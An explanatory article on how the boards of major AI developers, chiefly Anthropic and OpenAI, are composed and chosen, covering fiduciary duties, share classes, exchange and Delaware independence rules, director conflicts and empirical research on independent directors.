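# Board independence and composition at AI companies

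## What a board does and who runs the main AI companies

A board of directors is the small group that holds final legal authority over a corporation. Directors choose and supervise the chief executive and vote on the largest decisions, while the chief executive and other senior managers run the business from day to day and hire and direct everybody else. Most directors of a large company have a main job elsewhere and meet a handful of times a year, so they depend on management for much of what they know about it.

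These part-time directors have an unusual responsibility at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has argued that AI may affect outsiders on an unprecedented scale, through national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, and that law and custom have not yet adapted. If that is right, a board that can stop a product or dismiss a chief executive matters to many people who own no shares. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have both written special rules about who sits on their boards. How much these rules achieve depends on who chooses the directors, who can block a nominee or a decision or remove a sitting director, and whether public scrutiny, mostly press coverage, restrains the directors.

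### What directors decide

A start-up's board usually hires and fires senior managers, approves pay, stock options and the budget, and advises on long-range choices such as whether to sell the company (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Directors of a listed company, one whose shares the public can buy on an exchange, do much the same on a larger scale and also oversee the published accounts. An AI developer's board may also have to consider whether to release a model. Anthropic cites the deployment of a particular AI system as an example of a decision in which directors may weigh harm to outsiders against returns to investors.

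A director acting alone has almost no power, because the board acts by vote. Under the law of Delaware, the state where most large American companies register, a motion passes by default if a majority of all directors attend the meeting and a majority of those present vote for it. On a board of seven, four directors are enough for a valid meeting, and three of those four can pass a motion. A company's charter, its founding legal document, may require more votes or higher attendance, and may also say how ties are broken. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, counts six directors in Anthropic's seven seats in early October 2026 and reports that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force. An empty seat can therefore affect the outcome of a vote, because it can leave an even number of directors who may tie.

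Dismissing the chief executive normally takes the same simple majority. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. Nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave, as Fan and Nguyen recount, and within five days Altman was chief executive again under a new board.

Boards hand detailed work to committees of a few directors. Anthropic has one for safety and risk. In October 2026, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* listed its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Some boards have an observer, who may attend meetings but not vote.

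### The duties of care and loyalty

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are obligations to look after something on behalf of others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and consider a matter properly before they decide. Courts rarely second-guess the outcome. Delaware judges presume that informed directors with no personal stake acted properly, and only gross negligence breaches the duty. The textbook case involved Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company whose directors approved its sale after a two-hour meeting without a valuation study. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1985 that they had breached their duty. A year later, the state legislature allowed companies to adopt charter provisions that spare directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies have done so.

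A charter cannot excuse disloyalty in that way. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and forbids them to put their own interests, or those of another business they serve, ahead of the corporation's. A director with a personal stake in a deal will normally disclose it and leave the vote to the others. Delaware courts also treat it as bad faith for a board to make no honest attempt to monitor the company's central risks, although stockholders who bring such claims usually lose. At an AI developer, this monitoring duty is probably the one most closely related to safety. Directors who never arranged to hear about dangerous models would be more exposed to liability than directors who heard the warnings and misjudged them.

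The duties of care and loyalty mostly govern how directors make decisions. The organisation's legal form has much more influence on whose interests they should serve and who can hold them to it.

### Who elects directors and who can sue them

In an ordinary business corporation, stockholders elect the directors, may remove them, and may sue them for breach of duty. Such suits are often derivative, meaning that a stockholder sues on the corporation's behalf and any damages go to the corporation. When Anthropic explained why it wanted a different structure, it pointed out that only stockholders have these rights, so all the main ways of holding directors accountable push them towards investors' financial interests. Lawyers have long argued over whether directors may favour customers or the general public at investors' expense, but whatever the law permits, directors whom only investors can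 elect, remove or sue have good reason to please investors.

Venture capital firms that invest in young companies typically buy preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary (common) shares lack, and insist on board seats to limit their risk. Fan and Nguyen note that these firms often hold most of the voting power as a group, so the board answers mainly to the investors themselves.

A nonprofit has no stockholders or other owners. It may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it. Some nonprofits have voting members who elect the board, but in most, the sitting directors choose their own successors (a "self-perpetuating" board). Directors owe their duties to the organisation's charitable purpose. The state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces that purpose on behalf of the public, whose members generally cannot sue to enforce it themselves.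 Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, relied on this rule in a letter to the attorneys general with power over OpenAI's nonprofit. It argued that their authority over the nonprofit board's decisions allowed them to protect the charitable mission. However, attorneys general oversee many charities, and most nonprofit boards hear nothing from them in an ordinary year.

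A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, lists them as the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group, is also a public benefit corporation.

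How much the public benefit corporation form changes is disputed. Unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders still elect the board. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the three interests, so other people affected by the company's conduct cannot. Delaware also requires those stockholders to hold 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the form as allowing directors to pursue the three interests together. Anthropic thought this freedom useful but insufficient, because directors may weigh the public's interests but are not accountable to the public. Not For Private Gain objected more sharply in OpenAI's case, arguing that directors of a public benefit corporation would have no duty to advance the charitable mission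 over investors' interests, and that the restructuring then proposed would remove the existing obligation to put the mission first.

A director who holds back a profitable product for safety's sake has a much better defence against angry stockholders in a public benefit corporation than in an ordinary one. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even where near-term shareholder value suffers. This corporate form protects cautious directors once they are on the board but does little to get them there, which depends more on voting rights.

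### Share classes

A company can issue several classes of stock with different rights to profits and votes. Suppose a company sells 1,000 shares at $100 each. Public investors buy 900 Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder buys 100 Class B shares with ten votes each. The founder has supplied a tenth of the money, $10,000 of $100,000, but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6 percent. Where a simple majority of votes elects the board, the founder can fill every seat even if all the public investors vote against it.

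Suppose the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one. A founder who owns a fraction *f* of all the shares then outvotes everyone else when 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, which means when *f* is above one eleventh, or about 9.1 percent. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have ten-vote shares. Such shares usually turn into one-vote shares when their holder sells them, so a founder who keeps selling eventually loses control. In the example, selling 20 of the 100 Class B shares leaves the founder with 800 votes out of 1,720, or 46.5 percent.

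Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale to the public, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public shares, Class A, carry one vote each. Class N shares, mainly for strategic business partners, generally carry no votes, and Class E shares, for employees other than the founders, can vote on a few limited matters. The seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries a fixed 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, however much stock the company issues.

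The gap between money and votes is wide at Anthropic too, where the co-founders hold around an eighth of the company's value and a majority of the general vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Class A holdings for them that add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, they are worth roughly $141 billion, and The Tech Portal put the whole company at about $1.1 trillion at that price.

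Some share classes carry the right to fill particular board seats, regardless of their voting power on other matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust"), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, has one Class T share. The share pays nothing and generally has no vote on other matters, but it lets the Trust elect a majority of the directors. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, had 26 percent of the equity in OpenAI Group when the company restructured in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation can still appoint the entire board because it has special voting rights.

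### Who fills the seats in December 2026

| Company | Who fills the board seats |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group |
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four of the seven directors; the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Shareholders, among whom co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes |
| Meta | Shareholders, among whom founder Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes |
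| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders, among whom founder Elon Musk has most of the votes |

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and xAI is part of SpaceX, so the directors with final authority over their AI models also oversee search advertising at Alphabet and rockets at SpaceX. Founders hold the most shareholder votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given control of most or all of their board seats to a body whose stated job is to look after a public mission.

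The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells the models, share most of their members. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Altman sits on both. In July 2026 the Foundation added two financiers to each board: David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY. Two AI specialists, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are directors of the Foundation but non-voting observers at OpenAI Group, according to the Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, and Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined it in September.

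Anthropic's directors include two of its co-founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. According to the October list by loops, the Trust had chosen Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and its fourth seat was vacant. NDTV Profit pointed out that the Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, because it can only elect and remove directors. If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and all four would have to vote the same way at a full meeting of seven.

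## What makes a director independent

A director is independent under a given rule if they lack the ties to management or a controlling owner that the rule forbids. Stock exchanges, courts and charities make this distinction because a director who works for the chief executive, does business with the company or owes their career to its founder may well hesitate to vote to replace the chief executive. The rules differ, so the same person can be independent under one and not under another.

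People use "independent" to describe different relationships, which causes some of the confusion. Most American rules grew out of a worry that managers were choosing their own supervisors, so the most common meaning is independence from management. A director who meets this standard has no job at the company and takes no pay from it beyond a director's fee. A partner in a venture capital firm can easily meet it, and may be the board member most willing to dismiss a chief executive, but still wants a return on the fund's money. The head of a firm that buys from the company or supplies it has an interest in its prices and release dates. A director with no money at stake may still be the founder's old friend or former teacher. Independence from investors matters more at a company that has promised to put safety ahead of profit, but stock exchange rules barely address it.

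### The stock exchange rules

The two main American exchanges both require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The rulebook of the New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE, combines a general standard with a list of bright lines. Under the general standard, the board must decide for itself that a director has no material relationship with the company, whether directly or through an organisation in which the director is a partner, shareholder or officer. The bright lines rule some people out whatever the board thinks. In outline, a director is not independent who:

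- has worked for the company in the last three years, or has a close relative who was one of its executive officers in that time;
- has received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, apart from director's fees and pension (a close relative's pay usually counts too);
- works for the company's auditor;
- is an executive of another business whose pay committee includes one of the company's own executives, or was one within the last three years;
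- works for a business that paid the company, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2 percent of that business's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years.

Nasdaq's list is similar, but its payments test covers directors who are executives, partners or controlling shareholders of another organisation, and the limit is 5 percent of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. Suppose a bank with $20 billion of revenue buys $300 million of software a year from a developer with $5 billion of revenue, and the bank's chief executive joins the developer's board. The NYSE limit is 2 percent of the bank's revenue, which is $400 million, so the purchases don't disqualify the director. Nasdaq's limit is 5 percent of the developer's revenue, which is $250 million, so the purchases disqualify the director under its rules.

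The NYSE says that owning a significant amount of stock does not by itself prevent a director from counting as independent, because its concern is independence from management. The general standard could in principle disqualify investors, rivals and friends, but the director's fellow board members are the ones who apply it.

Independent directors must also fill the audit committee, the pay committee and the nominating committee, which proposes candidates for the board. Under the NYSE rules, a newly listed company needs one independent member on each committee at about the time of listing and a majority within 90 days. Within a year, all committee members and a majority of the board must be independent. Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's nominating committee, which these rules would allow for only the first year after listing unless the company had an exemption.

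The main exemption is for controlled companies, in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than half of the voting power for the election of directors. These companies don't need a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and pay committees, but they must still have an independent audit committee and disclose which exemptions they use. The usual justification is that a majority owner could elect whomever it liked anyway and can look after its own investment. However, the exemption removes a protection for outside shareholders at the companies where control is most concentrated.

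Meta meets the definition of a controlled company because Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes. OpenAI Group probably would too if it listed its shares, because the OpenAI Foundation elects every director, but the restructuring agreements would still require it to have a majority of independent directors. Anthropic is harder to classify because the founders hold most of the general vote but the Trust elects most of the directors.

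### Personal ties in the Delaware courts

Delaware judges decide whether a director could be impartial about a particular matter, usually after a stockholder has sued. They do not certify directors as independent in general. In a derivative suit, the stockholder must normally ask the board to pursue the claim first. The stockholder can skip that step by showing that at least half of the directors could not consider the request fairly, because each of them gained personally, faces a serious risk of liability, or lacks independence from someone who gained or faces that risk.

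A board with too many compromised members can also hand the decision on a stockholder suit to a special litigation committee of unconflicted directors, who investigate and may ask the court to end the suit. The software company Oracle did this in 2002, after stockholders accused four directors of selling shares on inside information. One of them, founder Larry Ellison, had sold about $894 million of stock within weeks. The committee's two members were Stanford professors who had joined the board after the trades. Their lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and the committee issued a 1,110-page report recommending that the case be dropped.

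In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), Leo Strine, then a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, refused to let the committee end the suit. He focused on the accused directors' ties to Stanford, where the committee's members were professors. One accused director also taught there and had taught one of the committee's members. Another was a major donor and had a conference centre named after him at the institute where that same member was a senior fellow. Ellison had given the university millions of dollars and was considering a $170 million scholarship programme around the time the professors joined Oracle's board.

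The committee replied that its members had tenure, and that none of the accused could harm their careers or finances. Strine accepted that nobody dominated or controlled them, but thought this was the wrong test. He gave the example of two rich brothers on the same board. Neither needs the other's money, but no sensible person would let one investigate the other. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote, and directors care about friendship, collegiality and their standing in the institutions they belong to. He thought the proper standard was whether a director is, for any substantial reason, unable to decide with only the corporation's best interests in mind. He added that a director would find it harder to sue a friend than to turn down the friend's proposal.

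*Oracle* is not typical. Judges seldom refuse such a committee's request, as Dallum (2009) noted, and Strine admitted that Delaware courts had been inconsistent about family and friendship. The committee also had to prove its own independence, whereas in most cases the stockholder has to prove that directors are not independent. The accused directors eventually won the suit, in 2004. That same year, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of Martha Stewart's company could fairly consider a claim against her even though they moved in the same social circles.

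The Delaware Supreme Court gave more weight to a closer relationship in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). After a listeria outbreak in 2015, the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Whether a stockholder could sue over the outbreak depended partly on whether one director, W.J. Rankin, was independent of the Kruse family, which ran the company. Rankin had started as an assistant to a member of the family and risen over nearly three decades to chief financial officer. The family had also led a fundraising effort for a local college, which then named a building after Rankin. The lower court had considered Rankin independent, partly because Rankin had once voted against the family's wishes. The Supreme Court thought that someone who owed the Kruses a career and a public honour could not impartially decide whether to sue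 one of them.

Under the stock exchanges' bright-line tests, Rankin's old job would have stopped counting against independence three years after it ended, and the college building would never have counted. Delaware's approach is better at catching ties like these, but only after something has gone wrong and a stockholder has paid lawyers to look for them.

### The presumption that Delaware added in 2025

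In March 2025 the Delaware legislature made it much harder to challenge directors of listed companies in this way. Tesla had moved its registration to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, and other companies were thinking of leaving. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many saw the new law as an effort to win such companies back.

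Section 144 of the Delaware Code now connects the courts' test to the exchanges'. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the exchange's criteria, a court must presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party. A stockholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction or a material relationship with somebody who does. Family, professional and "other" relationships can qualify, so friendship can still count. Nomination or election by an interested person is not in itself evidence of bias.

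The amendment also protects deals with a controlling stockholder from damages claims if, for example, a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves them. A stockholder of the power company Clearway Energy challenged this part of the law in 2025. The stockholder, who had accused Clearway of overpaying its majority owner for an asset linked to an Idaho wind project, argued that the legislature had unlawfully stripped the Court of Chancery of power and wiped out existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in February 2026 (Bookout, Micheletti and Larkin, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*).

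The first ruling on the presumption itself came in June 2026, in *Ayers v. Foley*. A stockholder of Fidelity National Financial had sued over a grant of shares to its founder and chairman. The company's board had found nine of its eleven directors independent under the NYSE rules. According to Bouchard, Darby and Lu, in *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, the judge held that the presumption also applies when a stockholder wants to sue without first asking the board to do so. Some directors had served on other boards with the chairman, invested in the same sports teams or had other business links with him, but these ties were not enough to rebut the presumption. The judge wrote that "a collection of trivial facts" could not succeed "simply by force of accumulation".

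Strine took nearly the opposite approach in *Oracle*, where he found that many separate links to Stanford added up to a reasonable doubt about independence. A court might still reach the same result today, since gifts of that size are not trivial and *Ayers* did not involve a special litigation committee. *Ayers* is also a trial judge's decision, and the Delaware Supreme Court could read the statute more narrowly. For now, though, a board's own finding that its members are independent counts for much more in court than it did two years ago.

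The presumption covers only companies with listed shares. Anthropic's directors could therefore benefit from it after November 2026, once the board has found them independent, but OpenAI Group's directors can't unless the company lists. Section 144's definition of a controlling stockholder already applies to both companies. It includes anyone with the right to elect a majority of the board, however little of the company they own, so both the Trust and the OpenAI Foundation seem to qualify. A stockholder who objected to a deal between OpenAI Group and the Foundation would need to show more than the Foundation's appointment of the directors who approved it.

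### Nonprofit directors and people without a financial stake

The rules about nonprofit boards focus on pay. In California, no more than 49 percent of the directors of a charity registered there may be people it has paid in the past year for work other than serving on the board, or their close relatives. The federal tax return that larger charities file defines independence more strictly, excluding any director who earned a salary from the organisation or more than $10,000 as a contractor. Delaware, where OpenAI registered its nonprofit, has no equivalent of California's cap, so the board's independence depended more on OpenAI's own rules.

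When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it said that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the new company at any time, and that only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. By 2023, OpenAI said on its website that a majority of its board was independent and that independent directors held no equity. Anthropic uses a similar idea for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members it calls financially disinterested.

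A rule against financial stakes in the company addresses a relationship that the stock exchanges do not restrict, so it would exclude a venture capitalist whom the NYSE would accept. If it covers only financial stakes, however, it would accept an employee on a fixed salary or a founder's closest friend.

| Director's tie | Stock exchange rules | Delaware courts | Rule against financial stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
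| Job at the company | Disqualifies for three years | Usually counts if the decision concerns the boss | Allowed, if pay includes no equity |
| Large shareholding, or a job with an investor | Allowed, unless the board finds a problem | Counts if the investor gains something that other stockholders don't | Disqualifies |
| Job with a customer or supplier | Disqualifies above a payment limit | Counts if the business is important to the director | Usually allowed |
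| Friendship with the founder | Allowed, unless the board finds a problem | Counts if the friendship is close enough | Allowed |

### Hard cases at OpenAI

Just before the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, and Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. The board was therefore "majority independent" only if one of the employees counted as independent. Altman was the obvious candidate because he had no direct equity and only a small indirect interest through a fund run by his former employer, Y Combinator. But under the exchange rules, a serving chief executive like Altman can never be independent. Toner complained in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had kept presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest, without telling the board that he owned OpenAI's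 start-up investment fund. OpenAI said that he had no financial interest in the fund and that the arrangement was temporary.

Equity was a poor measure of Altman's interests, because a chief executive's salary, reputation and power all depend on the company, and Altman had also invested in many other technology firms. When the discussion site Reddit agreed in May 2024 to supply its content to OpenAI, the announcement disclosed that he was a Reddit shareholder and that OpenAI's independent directors had approved the deal. Approval by independent directors is the normal remedy for such conflicts of interest, and it requires enough directors who really are independent. Chief executives sit on almost every corporate board, and their knowledge of the business is valuable, but it was a mistake to treat a chief executive's seat as a check on management.

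D'Angelo had no job at OpenAI, but he ran the question-and-answer site Quora, which launched a chatbot service called Poe in the winter of 2022–23. Poe gives its users access to models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so Quora was OpenAI's customer and, once ChatGPT became popular, its competitor. In early November 2023 OpenAI began letting users build and share customised chatbots, which Poe already did. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman less than two weeks later, and some commentators wondered about his motives.

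None of the NYSE's bright-line tests concerns competition. D'Angelo would have failed to qualify as independent under its rules only if Quora's payments to OpenAI had passed $1 million or 2 percent of Quora's revenue, or if his fellow directors had judged the relationship material. Federal antitrust law does restrict people from serving as directors or officers of two competing corporations above a certain size, but nobody showed that it applied to him. Another director, the investor Reid Hoffman, had left the board in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with his AI investments. In D'Angelo's favour, he had joined in 2018, long before Poe existed, and somebody who builds products on several companies' models can judge OpenAI's work better than most outsiders. The duty of loyalty required him to stay out of decisions where Quora's interests were at stake, but it is much harder to say whether dismissing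 a rival's chief executive is such a decision. D'Angelo stayed on when OpenAI replaced most of the board, and the new chair, Bret Taylor, had co-founded an AI company, Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

The most recent dispute is about two financiers who joined in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Both run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website, and Not For Private Gain (2026) warned that this may create conflicts of interest. OpenAI's own board decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence, so the campaign asked the company to disclose which directors it considers independent and by what standard.

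Both would probably pass the NYSE test. BNY's revenue was about $18.6 billion in 2024, so it could pay OpenAI up to roughly $370 million a year without disqualifying Vince. For Nubank, with revenue of about $11.5 billion, the limit is around $230 million. Neither company has published what it pays. Vince is also to chair OpenAI's audit committee as the company prepares for a possible share sale, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Federal rules for listed companies bar audit committee members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company, including fees for investment banking or financial advice paid to a firm where the member is an executive. The ban does not cover a customer's payments to the company, but if OpenAI were listed and hired BNY as a financial adviser, Vince could not stay on the committee.

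The argument for appointing them rests mainly on experience. The OpenAI Foundation emphasised that both had led large institutions through technological change. Vince spent 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, including as chief risk officer, and a company preparing to publish audited accounts has good reason to want a banker in charge of checking them. Customers also have a stake in how well the product works. A bank that runs its operations on OpenAI's models would suffer if they leaked data or failed, so its chief executive might press harder on security than a retired politician or a professor who doesn't depend on them.

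This argument is strongest for harms that fall on customers. Banks have no special reason to worry about a model that helps a stranger attack someone else's computers, and they may lose money if OpenAI holds back a better model for months. Their chief executives also want good terms and early access from the managers they are supposed to supervise. Disclosure and abstention can deal with a contract between OpenAI and BNY, but they work badly for a decision to delay a release, which affects every customer at once. Either the conflicted directors vote anyway, or the board decides without them and loses their expertise. Directors with no commercial link to OpenAI therefore matter more in such decisions than their share of the votes suggests.

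### Whether independent directors change results

Economists have studied for decades whether independent directors make a difference, mostly by measuring profits, share prices, pay and dismissals at large listed companies. Their findings are evidence about how well boards supervise managers, but only indirect evidence about safety.

The best-known study to find no benefit from board independence is *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, by Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002). They scored the boards of more than 900 large American companies by the proportion of independent directors minus the proportion of insiders, and compared the scores with stock returns and accounting results over about a decade. Companies with more independent boards did no better. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but there was no sign that this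 helped them.

Struggling companies tend to change their boards, so simple comparisons can hide a real benefit from outside directors. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010), avoids this problem by studying the American rules introduced after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The rules forced some companies to add outside directors while others already complied, so the first group changed its boards for reasons that had little to do with performance. Performance improved after outsiders joined companies whose business was easy for them to learn about, and got worse where it was hard. The paper judged this difficulty from how many stock analysts followed a company and how accurate and consistent their forecasts were.

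Outside directors probably find it hard to get the information they need to oversee an AI developer, because judging whether a model is dangerous takes technical skill and access to internal tests. If outside directors are less effective where information is hard to get, filling an AI company's board with distinguished outsiders could make it less effective, unless some of them are specialists or have staff who can investigate on their behalf.

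In *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010), Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen studied how share prices changed when directors in the United States died suddenly between 1994 and 2007. Sudden deaths are useful evidence because neither companies nor investors planned for them. When an independent director died, the company's share price fell by 0.85 percent on average, which suggests that investors valued these directors. The fall varied with how independent the director was and with the make-up of the rest of the board. A death also removes the director's knowledge and contacts, so independence may not account for the whole fall.

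Most later studies have found more benefit from independent directors than Bhagat and Black did. *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Brian Bolton, 2013) found that more independent boards went with worse operating results before the 2002 reforms and better ones afterwards. *The Supply of Corporate Directors and Board Independence* (Anzhela Knyazeva, Diana Knyazeva and Ronald Masulis, 2013) used the fact that companies near a large pool of potential directors tend to have more independent boards, and found that this greater independence raised company value and profits. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Lixiong Guo and Masulis, 2015) studied companies that the new exchange rules had forced to change, and concluded that independent boards and fully independent nominating committees supervised chief executives more strictly and were more willing to dismiss them.

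All of these studies define independence without considering friendship. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, 2009) added social ties, such as a shared university, military service or home region, for the hundred largest American companies. By the conventional definition, 87 percent of the boards were independent, compared with 62 percent when social ties also counted. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace a chief executive who did badly. Socially connected boards might have differed in other ways, but *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate, 2012) reached a similar conclusion by following what happened when directors died or retired. Ties between directors and the chief executive lowered company value, especially where little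 else restrained management. These results support Strine's view of human nature in *Oracle* and suggest that the 2025 presumption puts too much weight on a board's own findings.

When a director joined may matter as much as any tie. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, and their pay went up. Formally independent directors who joined under the current chief executive did not supervise effectively. Almost all of OpenAI's directors joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since it began, so every outside director joined under him, and whether a new director owes the seat to him depends on who found and chose the candidate.

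## How directors are found and chosen

Someone proposes each director, someone approves the choice, and someone later decides whether the director can stay. This last power probably affects independence most, since directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to please whoever holds it. Companies fill seats in four main ways, and one board may combine several.

| Method | Who proposes | Who approves | Who controls reappointment |
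|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed shareholders vote on the board's slate | The nominating committee | The board, then the shareholders | In practice, the nominating committee |
| Investors have reserved seats | The investor | The other shareholders, who have agreed in advance | The investor |
| A founder has most of the votes | The founder, or a committee the founder accepts | The founder | The founder |
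| The board chooses its own successors | Sitting directors | Sitting directors | Sitting directors |

### Shareholders voting on the board's slate

At a listed company without a dominant owner, such as Microsoft, the nominating committee looks for candidates and recommends a slate of one candidate per seat. The full board adopts the slate and puts it in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting. Most shareholders vote in advance, and the board's candidates usually run unopposed.

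Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote. Most large companies have adopted a stricter rule, under which a director with more votes against than for must offer to resign. The board then decides whether to accept the resignation.

A shareholder can nominate rival candidates, but has to pay for the campaign and persuade thousands of other investors. These campaigns occasionally succeed. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, won three of the company's twelve board seats after large asset managers backed the fund's candidates. A campaign takes longer against a staggered board, whose directors serve overlapping three-year terms, because shareholders can replace only about a third of them each year. The Standard reported that Anthropic plans to adopt staggered terms once most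 of its founders have gone and their special share no longer exists.

Shareholders rarely reject a company's nominees, so whoever suggests them has considerable power. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required American listed companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. In *Searching for Directors* (2025), Ferri, Ou and Wang looked for these disclosures for 20,746 independent directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2019, and found them for only 5,590, or 27 percent. Within that group, search firms had recommended 42 percent, sitting independent directors 29 percent, and the chief executive or another executive 20 percent.

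The true share of candidates recommended by executives is probably higher than disclosed, because companies seemed less willing to name the source when the chief executive was likely behind the recommendation. Search firms widened the pool somewhat. Twenty-six percent of their candidates had a direct professional connection to a board member, compared with 42 percent of those recommended by independent directors. But when a search firm's candidate did have such a connection, it was to the chief executive in 70 percent of cases.

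Ferri and colleagues found little support for the idea that chief executives recommend directors because they know many experienced managers. The chief executives' candidates had no better executive experience than those of the independent directors, and share prices did not rise more when companies announced their appointments. Candidates recommended by the chief executive were more common where the chief executive was powerful, for example because the same person also chaired the board. Once in office, they drew more opposition from shareholders, which suggests that they sided with management more often. The study can't prove that being recommended by the chief executive makes a director more lenient, since powerful chief executives may lead companies that shareholders dislike for other reasons.

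Directors chosen with a chief executive's help can still remove him. In 2011 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard let its new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, sit on a committee searching for new directors. The committee picked four people with professional ties to him, and investors complained. The board still dismissed him that September.

### Seats for investors

Start-ups rarely hold contested board elections. Founders and investors instead sign a voting agreement when the investment is made, promising to vote for each other's nominees. A typical agreement lets the founders name some directors and the lead investor name others, and leaves a seat for someone acceptable to both sides, who can break ties. The investment firm can usually replace its nominee at any time, so that director depends on the firm. The tie-breaking director needs the continued goodwill of both sides.

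In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) traced this pattern through 7,780 start-ups between 2002 and 2017. After the first investment round, the median board had three members, and founders or other executives controlled 47 percent of boards. After the second round, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director. At 36 percent of companies, neither executives nor investors had a majority, which left the independent directors to settle disagreements. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62 percent of boards.

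Founders usually lost control in two steps. When founders lost control of a board from one year to the next, neither they nor the investors had a majority on the new board in 71 percent of cases. When control of a divided board changed, investors gained it in 85 percent of cases. Founders' shrinking shareholdings explained only part of this. Ewens and Malenko also point to the founder's knowledge, which is hardest to replace before the company has a product to sell.

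An independent director who breaks ties on a start-up's board serves a different purpose from one at a listed company. American law does not require start-ups to have independent directors, yet about half had at least one in any given year. Founders and investors who only wanted advice could hire an adviser without giving up a vote. Ewens and Malenko argue that the independent director's vote reassures both sides, because investors can't force a sale that benefits only them and founders can't cling to a failing plan. Their evidence fits this explanation, since an independent director with the deciding vote was 19 percent more likely when the first funding round included a venture firm with a record of replacing chief executives, and less likely when the investors had backed the same founder before.

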